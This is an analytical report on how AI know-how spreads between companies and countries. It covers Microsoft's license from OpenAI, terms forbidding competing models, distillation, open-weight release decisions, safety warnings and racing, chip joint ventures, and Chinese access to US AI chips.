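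| Weights | Run the model, adapt it and, if the license permits, sell access to it | Train a comparable model from scratch |
| Training methods | Train its own models, if it has the staff, data and computers | Compete without those resources |
| Full rights to models, code and methods | Compete with the developer in most of its business | Use later inventions once the rights end |

Selling a model's answers is like exporting battery cells, in that the buyer gets a product without the technology behind it. The AI developer can also cut off a buyer who breaks the rules. Publishing the weights permanently ends that control because nobody can recall the copies. Even then, the weights reveal little about which data the developer chose, which experiments failed, or how its engineers kept thousands of chips working together. In Bell's scheme of technology transfer, weights let a recipient operate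 the technology and adapt it somewhat, while training methods give it the know-how to make something new.

### Microsoft's license from OpenAI

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019. By June 2026, it had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it promised, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. In return, Microsoft received shares, a license to OpenAI's technology, and a large customer for its cloud-computing service, Azure.

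Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their license in October 2025. According to Microsoft (2025), the new agreement separated OpenAI's research methods from its finished models. Microsoft could use the confidential methods through 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The same cutoff applied to models that OpenAI built only for research or internal use, but not to weights, model designs or the code for running and adapting models. Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then.

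OpenAI therefore gave Microsoft the shortest access to the know-how that would most help it train rival models. But Microsoft's engineers will still have the knowledge they gain before 2030. The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology for this before the panel confirmed AGI, limits on computing power would apply, but Microsoft said those limits were far above what developers then used to train leading models.

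Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again in April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), its license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* explains that OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other companies. OpenAI can also sell all its products through any cloud provider, although new products normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. The announcement mentions only "models and products", so it is unclear whether the 2025 terms for research methods still apply.

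Microsoft now pays nothing extra when it uses OpenAI's models more. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in April that the license was "royalty free" and that Microsoft fully planned to "exploit" it. A technology's owner would normally lose by giving up payments that rise with a competitor's sales, as in the earlier Cournot examples.

In exchange, the April terms removed the exclusivity that had kept OpenAI from reaching customers of other clouds. Microsoft had hinted at disputing a deal OpenAI made with Amazon in February, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes the company. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents.

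Microsoft's stake in OpenAI also gives it a reason to compete less aggressively with OpenAI. In the simplest Cournot model, two firms each earn a profit of 0.111 at a price of 0.333. If one firm owns 27 percent of the other, as Microsoft did of OpenAI in October 2025, it bears part of any loss it causes the other, so it produces less. The price rises to 0.366 and the partly owned firm's profit to 0.134. The effect disappears if the owner's managers ignore the stake, and it shrinks if new investors dilute the stake.

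Microsoft also earns a lot when OpenAI does well. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11 percent of its total and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising. Licensees usually pay the owner of the technology, but most of the money now flows from OpenAI to its licensee, Microsoft, because OpenAI buys computing power from Microsoft and shares revenue with it.

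Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models but has also begun to compete with them. Nadella told investors in July that Microsoft had announced more than a dozen new models of its own. One of them, MAI-Code-1-Flash, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. Microsoft designs its products so that it can replace any model with another. It still relies on OpenAI and Anthropic for the most demanding work, so OpenAI has mainly lost routine tasks to date.

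It is unclear how much the license helped Microsoft compete with OpenAI. Microsoft had money, computers and researchers, and could probably have built cheap models for common tasks without OpenAI's help. If so, refusing the license would only have delayed the competition, and OpenAI would have lost its main early investor.

### Contracts that forbid competing models

Ordinary customers get far fewer rights than Microsoft. OpenAI's 2025 *Business terms* forbade business customers to use a model's output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's own. The terms made exceptions for models that only sort or classify data, provided the customer kept those models to itself, and for adapting OpenAI's own models through its service. A revised agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms.

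Anthropic's restriction is broader. Its *K12 terms*, which cover schools, prohibit customers from using the service to build any competing product, including a competing model, or reselling the service without approval. ConductAtlas recorded the same clause in Anthropic's general commercial terms in May 2026 and notes that such restrictions may raise antitrust questions in the United States.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, also restrict the software that customers install on their own computers. Customers may not modify it or pass it on, and they must delete every copy when the contract ends. The software is for connecting to OpenAI's services, so a customer that breaks these terms still doesn't have the model.

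These clauses resemble a license that limits the licensee's field. They restrict recipients that would compete with the developer while leaving it free to sell to everyone else. But "competing" is hard to define when a developer keeps entering new businesses. A company that builds a coding tool on Claude may find a year later that Anthropic sells one too.

Some developers have cut off or restricted customers that were competitors or tied to one. Anthropic sharply reduced the coding company Windsurf's access in June 2025, with less than a week's notice, according to AI Hackers' *Anthropic ToS changes 2025*, a web page of unclear authorship. OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf at the time, so selling to Windsurf would have brought Anthropic fees but also strengthened a rival. Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself in August 2025, according to the same page.

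### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Developers distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A customer can also distill a developer's model by training on the answers it has bought. Selling answers therefore creates a spillover, because the customer pays only for the answers and not for the abilities its own model gains from them.

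In 2023, researchers at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 training examples for less than $500. They used the examples to train a small model called Alpaca, which handled simple instructions in much the same way as the OpenAI model. OpenAI's terms barred using its models' output to develop competing models, so the researchers restricted Alpaca to academic use.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. If Anthropic had earned 10 cents per exchange, it would have received about $1.6 million, which is little compensation if the answers helped three competitors catch up.

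A simple example shows how much a leading developer can lose when a rival catches up. Suppose the leader's AI model has a quality of 1 and the rival's has a quality of 0.8. Each user gains t times the model's quality, minus its price, where t is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across users. Running a model costs nothing, and the two developers compete on price. The leader charges 0.125 and earns 0.078, while the rival charges 0.050 and earns 0.016. If distillation raises the rival's quality to 0.9, the leader's profit falls to 0.042.

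The rival's profit also falls, to 0.009, because the two models are now closer substitutes and both developers have to cut their prices. A rival this close to the leader gains from distillation only if it later overtakes the leader or can earn money in some other way.

Companies disagree about how much distillation happens. OpenAI said in January 2025 it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that text it had gathered from the web might contain some. Both could be partly right, since people post so many AI answers online that even a careful developer will collect some.

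The effect on a rival's abilities is even harder to measure. Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and they count exchanges, not what the other companies learned from them. A developer that publishes a model only a few months behind the leaders might have distilled their models, but it might also have strong researchers who read the same papers. A developer that relied on distillation alone would never get ahead, so distillation explains a short delay better than a lead.

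Developers respond to distillation partly by hiding more of their models' output. Since 2024, OpenAI has shown users only summaries of the reasoning that its models write before they answer. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, a better user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning for safety. The full reasoning would be especially useful for distillation because it contains the steps as well as the result. Some metals firms similarly protected technology in Brazil by putting it in sealed boxes.

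A contract is a weaker defense because it binds only the customers who accept it, and a rival can buy similar answers elsewhere. AI developers are in much the same position as the chemical firms with similar processes, except that they can try to refuse the customers they suspect and sell to the rest.

### Limits by country and owner

Anthropic refuses some customers because of who owns them. It already barred customers in China and certain other places, but Chinese-owned companies had been getting access through subsidiaries registered in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the bar to any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in those places, wherever the company operates.

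Anthropic gave several reasons, including that Chinese law could force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also said these companies could use distillation to improve their own models and compete with American and allied firms. The second reason explicitly describes a competitive threat, although Anthropic presented it as a matter of national interest.

Refusing to share a technology can encourage others to develop their own, as happened when Japanese firms withheld video recorder technology from South Korea. OpenAI's products are unavailable in China, and Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) credits their absence with spurring Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to build their own models. These companies had strong reasons to do so anyway, including a large home market and a government that wanted domestic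 suppliers. The American refusals probably brought them more customers at home rather than prompting them to build models.

### Who publishes weights

The leading open-weight models come mostly from China. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how far open-weight models trail the best publicly available closed models. He estimated that on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

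How far open-weight models lag depends on the skill measured. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for cybersecurity in October. Both estimates leave out models that developers use only internally or show only to selected customers, so the lag behind the best existing models is larger.

Amazon released its Ergo model with open weights on December 1. Ergo reportedly passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent (The Rundown AI, 2026, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*). The French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October (The Next Web, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

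OpenAI is one of several developers that have changed their policy on releasing model weights. It published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but withheld those of the larger models that followed. In August 2025 it released open weights again, for two smaller models. Its agreement with Microsoft that October allowed it to release more open-weight models if they met certain capability criteria. Microsoft had an interest in limiting such releases, since an exclusive license is worth less if the owner gives similar technology away.

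Meta, the owner of Facebook, moved in the opposite direction. It published the weights of its Llama models for several years. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that selling access to models was not Meta's business. By July 2025, he was warning that more powerful AI raised new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. When Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it withheld the weights.

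### Do followers and firms with other products share more?

The example with two models of different quality suggests that both the leader and the follower should be more willing to share a model if its users also buy other things from them, such as cloud computing. Suppose each user brings the developer c in other sales. The follower, whose model has a quality of 0.8, does best to give it away once c reaches 0.08. The leader does best to wait until c reaches 0.20, because it would give up a higher price.

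When the follower charges nothing, its share of all users rises from 31 to 50 percent, so its technology share also grows. It earns 0.040 from its other business. When it had no other business, it earned 0.016 from selling access. The leader's profit falls from 0.078 to 0.050. Publishing a model can therefore hurt a stronger competitor even when it brings the follower little money.

The evidence that followers share more is fairly good. The three developers with the strongest public models all keep them closed, and the best open-weight models come from companies several months behind. Google follows the same pattern with its own models, publishing the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models, and selling access to Gemini, its best one. Choi described a similar case, in which a firm licenses an older technology because it fears helping a future competitor.

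Developers that trail the leaders don't always release their models openly, though. Meta kept Muse Spark closed even though it trailed the leading models at launch. Open release could also be a cause of falling behind, because a developer that gives its models away earns less money to train the next one. Fosfuri's result on market share is open to the same problem of reverse causation.

The evidence that developers publish models to support their other products is more mixed. Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use, and it publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, which give people another reason to buy chips. Amazon sells cloud computing and published Ergo. But Google also has a large cloud business and keeps Gemini closed, while Moonshot and Mistral have no comparable business and publish anyway. Meta earned its money from advertising both when it published Llama and when it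 withheld Muse Spark, so that business can't explain the change.

A cloud provider also can't count on getting all the extra sales. Someone who downloads Ergo can run it on Microsoft's computers or their own, so c is smaller when the weights are published than when the model is free only on Amazon's cloud.

Amazon also has reason to want cheap models because the companies it buys models from could raise their prices. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that no single model would dominate, that more companies were interested in open models, and that Amazon's own models helped it control costs, 陆 reported. But Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. An open model that took many customers from Anthropic would cost Amazon money. Ergo is probably too far behind to win many of those customers for demanding work.

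Open weights can also reassure buyers, which may explain why companies without other products publish them. A company that builds its software around a closed model depends on one supplier, which could raise the price or withdraw the model. If the weights are public, several cloud companies can run the same model and compete on price. These cloud companies act as second sources, like the extra chip supplier in Farrell and Gallini's example.

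The reassurance may be especially valuable for developers outside the United States. A foreign bank might refuse to send its data to a Chinese company's servers but agree to run a Chinese model on its own. Mistral sells to customers with a similar concern. In July, Microsoft announced that it would offer Mistral's models on its Sovereign Cloud, where customers can run them on equipment they control, with no connection to outside networks.

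### China considers controls of its own

The Chinese government may limit how much its companies share. In July 2026, *China eyes AI model curbs as tech rivalry moves beyond chips* (Wang, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DigiTimes, reported that China was considering restrictions on AI models. Two weeks later, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) listed model weights, training data and chip designs as things Beijing might control. DigiTimes also described the debate as "rumored", so these reports are evidence that officials were discussing controls but don't show that they had decided on any.

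China already controls other technologies in this way. In July 2025, it began requiring a license to export certain methods for making the cathode material in lithium iron phosphate batteries, the type that Ford makes with CATL's process.

Unlike a control on battery know-how, a control on weights wouldn't let the government approve some foreign recipients and refuse others, because publishing weights exports them to every country at once. The government would have to stop publication or make developers offer their models only through a paid service. It also couldn't retrieve weights that developers had already published, and the public could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro in December.

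Controls would make more sense for China if its models took the lead. While they trail, China gives up little by publishing them, and doing so weakens the American companies that sell access. In the example, a follower that gives its model away cuts the leader's profit by 36 percent. A leading model has more commercial value, and foreign competitors could learn more from it. Chinese developers might oppose controls even if they led, since open weights are one of their best ways to win foreign customers. A government worried about military or security uses might still restrict a model that trails, so controls wouldn't prove that Chinese officials think their models are ahead.

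### Competition, safety and the law

A developer can withhold a model for competitive, safety and legal reasons at the same time. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, training data and methods out of its technical report, citing both competition among developers and the safety risks of such models. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more, because either one would have led to the same decision.

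What a company withholds, and from whom, gives some indication of its motives. If the motive is safety, the company should withhold dangerous abilities from anyone who might misuse them. If it is competition, the company should also withhold harmless information that would help a rival. If the reason is legal, the restrictions should differ between countries. Under Anthropic's ownership rule, a Chinese-owned shop in Singapore can't use Claude to write advertisements, but a locally owned one can. Safety in the narrow sense can't explain that difference, although Anthropic's worry that a government might compel its customers to cooperate could.

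Anthropic's treatment of Claude Mythos Preview looks more like a safety decision. In April 2026, the company disclosed that this unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access and started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the software. Google, one of Anthropic's closest competitors, was among the partners that could use the model. A company thinking only of competition would probably have left Google out. But the announcement also benefited Anthropic by showing customers and investors how capable the model was. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

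Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory with verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous ability. A public warning helps defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory may have made an advance, since advanced projects find such abilities more often. A rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. Confirmation of the danger makes that less attractive, while signs that the laboratory is ahead make it more attractive.

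Suppose that 60 percent of dangerous findings come from laboratories with a valuable lead, and that the rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 50 percent likely to have one. A warning is worth 1 to the laboratory, and the burden of issuing it is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 5. If the rival speeds up, the laboratory loses 2 if it has a valuable lead and 1 if it doesn't.

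If the rival sped up after every warning, no laboratory would gain by issuing one. If it never did, laboratories with and without a lead would warn equally often, 60 percent of warnings would come from leaders, and the rival would gain by speeding up. The rival therefore speeds up after a quarter of the warnings. Laboratories with a lead then report 10 percent of their dangerous findings, and the others report 15 percent. A warning is then equally likely to come from either kind of laboratory, so the rival does equally well whether or not it speeds up.

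Now suppose a government offers a reward that raises the value of a warning from 1 to 2.

| | Value of a warning: 1 | Value of a warning: 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous findings that laboratories report | 12 percent | 24 percent |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| Dangerous findings that lead the rival to speed up | 3 percent | 12 percent |

The number of warnings doubles, but the rival speeds up four times as often. The mix of laboratories behind the warnings stays the same, so an official who checked only the number and quality of warnings would not notice that the race had sped up.

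A warning can still make everyone safer. If a laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it along with everyone else, it will warn its rival only when the protection reduces that risk by more than the rival's faster research adds. Outside payments remove this safeguard, because a laboratory might then issue a warning for the money even if the total risk went up. Ding found that a reward can reduce accidents when the laboratory itself has little to lose from an accident, but only if the reward is below a certain size.

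These results are theoretical, and Ding does not test them on data. They also depend on the assumption that the rival can catch up. If it had no hope of doing so, news of progress would discourage it, and leading laboratories might be glad to announce their findings. The warning in the model also reveals nothing about performance, whereas Anthropic published benchmark results for Mythos Preview along with its warning. Shortly afterward, OpenAI expanded a program that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools, but it had started that program in February. Ding concludes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

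There is better evidence that news of a rival's progress can change what a developer works on. OpenAI has said it began focused work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. That case involved mathematical prestige rather than a safety warning, but it shows how quickly a developer can redirect its researchers.

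Ding also considers a confidential channel through which a laboratory can report a danger to a smaller group of defenders instead of the public. Some laboratories with a lead would then report privately. The rival would have less reason to react to public warnings, so it would speed up after fewer of them. But fewer defenders would learn of the privately reported dangers, which matters most when the vulnerable software is widely used.

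## Do investment and joint production spread the ability to make advanced AI?

An AI developer that wants to catch up needs know-how and the thousands of specialized chips it takes to train an advanced model. Only a few companies can design or make these chips. Companies share parts of this work abroad through licenses, joint ventures, foreign plants and data centers. Some of these deals let the recipient do little more than operate the technology, while others help it start making its own.

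| Deal | Main competitive threat | What the owner held back | What the recipient could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD licenses a server processor to a Chinese joint venture (2016) | Intel threatened AMD | Later generations of the processor | Sell the processor in China and develop successors |
| IBM teaches a chip process to Rapidus of Japan (from 2022) | Rapidus threatens other chipmakers, but not IBM | Nothing obvious, though IBM can't teach mass production | Make working test transistors |
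| TSMC of Taiwan builds plants in the United States, Japan and Germany | Samsung and Intel threaten TSMC | The newest processes and most research | Buy chips made locally |
| Nvidia opens its chip-to-chip links (2025) | Customers' own AI chips threaten Nvidia | Its AI chip designs and software | Connect their own chips to Nvidia's |
| American companies back data centers in the United Arab Emirates (from 2024) | Chinese suppliers threaten American ones | Chip designs and manufacturing | Run and train models at home |
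| XPeng of China supplies driving software to Volkswagen (from 2023) | Chinese carmakers threaten Volkswagen | Not public | Sell cars in China with competitive driving software |

### AMD's license and what Hygon makes now

AMD lost $660 million in 2015 and had under 1 percent of the market for server processors, which Intel dominated. In 2016 it licensed a new processor design to a joint venture with THATIC, a Chinese investment company, for $293 million plus royalties. AMD took 51 percent of the company that held the rights to the design and 30 percent of Hygon, which developed and sold the chips.

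Most of the sales that a new Chinese processor could take were Intel's. Suppose the price is 1 − Q, where Q is total output, and Intel produces at no cost while AMD has a cost of 0.3 per unit. Intel earns 0.188 and AMD earns 0.018. If AMD licenses a newcomer with the same cost as its own, Intel's profit falls by 0.028 and AMD's profit from its own sales falls by 0.008. AMD can collect the newcomer's profit of 0.010 as a fee, for a net gain of 0.002. As Fosfuri found among chemical firms, a technology owner with a small market share loses little by licensing.

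Hygon's first processor was nearly identical to AMD's own, apart from changes such as Chinese encryption methods. AMD did not license the next generation. In June 2019 the US government put Hygon and its partners on the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that American firms can't supply without a government license, and AMD stopped helping.

Hygon kept developing the processor without AMD. It listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in 2022, and its revenue reached 9.2 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) in 2024. It now makes both server processors and accelerators, the chips that do most AI calculations. In *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen (2026) listed Hygon among more than ten chipmakers whose products could run a new model from the Chinese developer SenseTime on the day of its release in November.

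The license clearly enabled Hygon to do more than operate another firm's technology. But Chinese government buyers also favored domestic processors, and that demand would have helped any local firm with a usable design. The case is weaker evidence about AI because the 2016 deal concerned general-purpose server processors, and it is unclear how much Hygon's accelerators draw on AMD's technology.

### IBM and Rapidus

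In 2015, IBM paid the contract chipmaker GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its loss-making chip factories but kept its research laboratory in Albany, New York. In 2021, IBM showed a test chip made with a 2-nanometer process. The number is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

In December 2022 IBM agreed to develop this process further with Rapidus, a company that Toyota, Sony and other Japanese firms had founded that year with government support. Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to Albany. In July 2025 it announced that it had made working 2-nanometer transistors at its own plant in Hokkaido, and it aims to begin mass production in 2027.

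IBM is in much the same position as Scientific Design, the engineering firm that licensed ethylene glycol technology to almost anyone. It doesn't sell chipmaking services, so it has no customers for them to lose to Rapidus. It also designs processors that other companies make, so it would benefit from another supplier. Other chipmakers did have something to lose. GlobalFoundries sued IBM in 2023, alleging that IBM had given its trade secrets to Rapidus, and the two companies settled in January 2025.

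A firm that is willing to share its know-how may not know everything the recipient needs. IBM has never run a high-volume plant for 2-nanometer chips, and chipmakers learn how to raise their yield, the share of chips that work, mostly from production. A low yield can make a process unprofitable even if every transistor design is sound. Rapidus will have to learn on its own how to raise its yield, so its yields after 2027 will be better evidence of how well the transfer from IBM worked than its test transistors are.

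### TSMC's plants abroad

TSMC makes chips that other companies design, including most of Nvidia's AI chips. Its first Arizona plant began producing 4-nanometer chips in late 2024, about two years after TSMC started making the next generation, 3-nanometer chips, in Taiwan. It began 2-nanometer production in Taiwan in late 2025. That year it raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion and said that about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips would eventually be there.

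Both TSMC and Taiwan's government have reasons to keep the newest generation of chipmaking technology at home. TSMC's engineers solve early production problems faster when the plant is near the research center. The government treats the industry as a source of security. In 2025 its officials said that plants abroad must stay at least one generation behind, and later that year they described a lag of two generations.

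TSMC owns the Arizona plants outright. In Japan and Germany it holds a majority of the shares, alongside partners such as Sony, Toyota, Bosch and Infineon, which buy chips and don't compete with TSMC in making them for others. This fits the finding by Chemmanur and colleagues that firms license technology to customers more readily than to rivals.

TSMC's plants in the United States and Japan give those countries a local supply of chips and some trained engineers, but no American or Japanese company has acquired TSMC's manufacturing process through them. Intel has plants near TSMC's in Arizona and still has to develop its own process. TSMC's most public complaint about a leak concerns someone who worked at its headquarters. In November 2025 the company sued a former senior vice president who had joined Intel, saying he would probably pass on trade secrets. Intel rejected the accusation.

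### Nvidia opens its links

A large AI model runs on many chips at once, so the connections between chips matter almost as much as the speed of the chips themselves. For years Nvidia reserved its fast link, NVLink, mostly for its own products. In May 2025 it announced NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies build the link into their chips. Early partners included the chip designers Marvell and MediaTek. Qualcomm and Fujitsu planned to connect their processors to Nvidia's AI chips.

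Two threats explain why Nvidia opened its link. Its largest customers, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips, and a month earlier a group including AMD, Google, Microsoft and Meta had published UALink, a shared standard for the same kind of connection. If Nvidia had kept its link closed, a customer with its own AI chip would have had to leave Nvidia's system altogether.

Through NVLink Fusion, Nvidia shared only its technology for connecting chips. It kept the designs of its AI chips and the software that developers write for them, and at launch, any system using NVLink Fusion still had to contain some Nvidia chips. The US Office of Technology Assessment described the same kind of arrangement decades ago, in which a licensee makes the cable but imports the connectors.

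Amazon belongs to the group behind UALink, but in December 2025 it said that a future version of its Trainium AI chip would support Nvidia's NVLink Fusion. Nvidia has accepted that it may sell Amazon fewer AI chips because of Trainium, in order to keep its own technology in Amazon's data centers.

### Data centers in the Gulf

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in April 2024. G42 had used equipment from Huawei, which now also makes AI chips, and agreed to remove Chinese hardware. In May 2025 G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others announced a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. That November the US government allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading chips each.

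The American companies had reason to sell, since refusing might have lost the customer to Chinese suppliers. They didn't share their chip designs, so the Emirates can't make the chips, and the US government can stop further shipments. Because the Emirates needs regular deliveries of new chips, its buildings give it only limited independence.

A data center can still help a country train models if the country has the researchers. A government institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 40B, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2023, on 384 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, so it had the know-how before the large data centers arrived. The data centers add computing power, which a country without such researchers could use only to run other people's models.

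### Volkswagen learns from a Chinese carmaker

Volkswagen was one of the foreign companies that brought car technology to China through joint ventures. In 2023 the Chinese carmaker BYD overtook Volkswagen as China's best-selling car brand. That July, Volkswagen agreed to pay about $700 million for 4.99 percent of XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, and to develop cars with it. In November 2025 XPeng said that Volkswagen would be the first outside customer for its new driving software, an AI model that turns camera images into steering and braking, and would also use XPeng's AI chip.

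XPeng sold about 190,000 cars in 2024, less than 1 percent of the Chinese market, so, like AMD, it can expect a stronger Volkswagen to gain sales mostly from other companies. If XPeng had refused, Volkswagen could have bought driving software from one of several other Chinese firms, including Huawei and Momenta.

XPeng's software gives Volkswagen a product it can sell in China within a few years, but Volkswagen's engineers may still be unable to build the next version. The contract terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the code and training methods XPeng shares. Volkswagen's joint venture with Horizon Robotics, a Chinese maker of driving chips, gives it another option. Starting with the 2027 model year, Volkswagen can't use XPeng's software in the United States, which bars Chinese software from the connected and automated systems of new cars.

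### When robot users share data

Driving software and robots improve with use, because each car or robot collects data that developers can use to train the next version. A company that pools its data with a competitor learns faster, but so does the competitor. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) models two identical firms that each operate a fleet of machines such as robots. At the start, the firms pool their data only if both agree. Each fleet becomes more productive in the next period, and the gain is larger if the firms have pooled their data.

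But the price falls when both firms produce more. Suppose the price is 1 − Q, the size of each fleet is fixed, and pooling makes each fleet 20 percent more productive than with its own data alone.

| | Output without pooling | Each firm earns | Output with pooling | Each firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fleets | 0.30 | 0.105 | 0.36 | 0.115 |
| Large fleets | 0.55 | 0.124 | 0.66 | 0.112 |

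Only the firms with small fleets share their data. Pooling would cost the large-fleet firms 0.023 in total, but buyers would gain 0.067 from the lower price. With a price of this form, pooling is profitable for the firms only if output with pooling and output without it add up to less than 1. More generally, it is profitable if a 1 percent fall in price increases sales by more than 1 percent throughout the range between those two outputs.

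The results are more mixed when firms can also choose the size of their fleets. Tong and Manea solved examples with three types of market by computer. In two of them, pooling data slightly reduced the number of robots that firms bought early on, because each firm relied partly on the other's data. Additional competitors didn't always make sharing less attractive, and in a market that could absorb a lot of extra output, they slightly increased the gain from sharing.

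Nobody has tested the model on data. In the model, firms use the robots, and the company that makes them is a passive supplier. In practice, makers often train one control program on data from all their machines, so they may decide who learns from whom. A maker would also have reason to sell its first robots cheaply to collect data sooner.

Tong and Manea contrast China, where platforms combine data from many sites, with the more fragmented American market. China installed over half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. If pooling data speeds up learning, the country with fewer separate pools has an advantage. But the model also implies that rival firms may resist if a government tells them to share.

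### Few studies measure the spread of AI

Very few studies measure how far foreign investment spreads the ability to make advanced AI. The strongest evidence on Chinese joint ventures, from Choi and colleagues and from Jiang and colleagues, covers 1997 to 2013, when AI chips were a tiny part of the chip industry. Most of the ventures were in ordinary manufacturing.

That work would be hard to repeat for AI. Choi and colleagues studied 176 Chinese partners, but only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips. AI developers also keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them, so patent citations miss much of what spreads. Governments intervened in most of the important deals, which makes it hard to separate the effects of what a firm learned from the effects of the subsidies it received.

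Microsoft's research center in Beijing, opened in 1998, gives some idea of what such a study might find. In 2015 four of its researchers published ResNet, a design that let developers train much deeper neural networks. Two later joined Megvii, a Chinese AI company, and another joined Momenta, which now supplies driving software to foreign carmakers such as Mercedes-Benz and Toyota.

Microsoft had no Chinese partner here, and the spillover came from researchers changing jobs. The laboratory had published its results, so anyone could have used ResNet. The companies that hired ResNet's inventors gained their skill in designing the next model. We can't tell from one famous laboratory how often this happens, and some of these researchers might have joined Chinese companies even if the laboratory had not existed.

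### What China can buy, smuggle and rent

The disputes over AI chips are about selling chips rather than licensing technology, so a Chinese buyer gets computing power but not the know-how to make the chips. From October 2022, exporters needed a US export license to send advanced AI chips to China, and officials would refuse it by default. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese buyers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue.

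The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this policy into a rule in January. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, now considers applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Exporters must certify that American customers won't face delays, and a US laboratory must test the chips. For each product, shipments to China can't exceed half of shipments to American customers.

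US officials approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four buyers highlighted by a House committee are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military. The Pentagon added some of them only after officials had approved their licenses.

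The approvals may not have led to many deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark them as "Approved, not shipped". In November, Nvidia assumed no data-center revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter.

Chinese firms also get American chips through smuggling and remote rental. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). The same article cites research from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, finding that a quarter of China's AI computing comes from chips abroad that Chinese firms rent remotely. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026)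 estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power.

Renting was growing fast. In *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an article on the Russian site ServerNews, Авдеев (2026) reported an October forecast that Chinese firms would rent the equivalent of 1 million H100s abroad in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The approved exports would also equal roughly 1 million H100s if every chip were about as fast as an H200, which calculates at the same speed as an H100 but has more memory.

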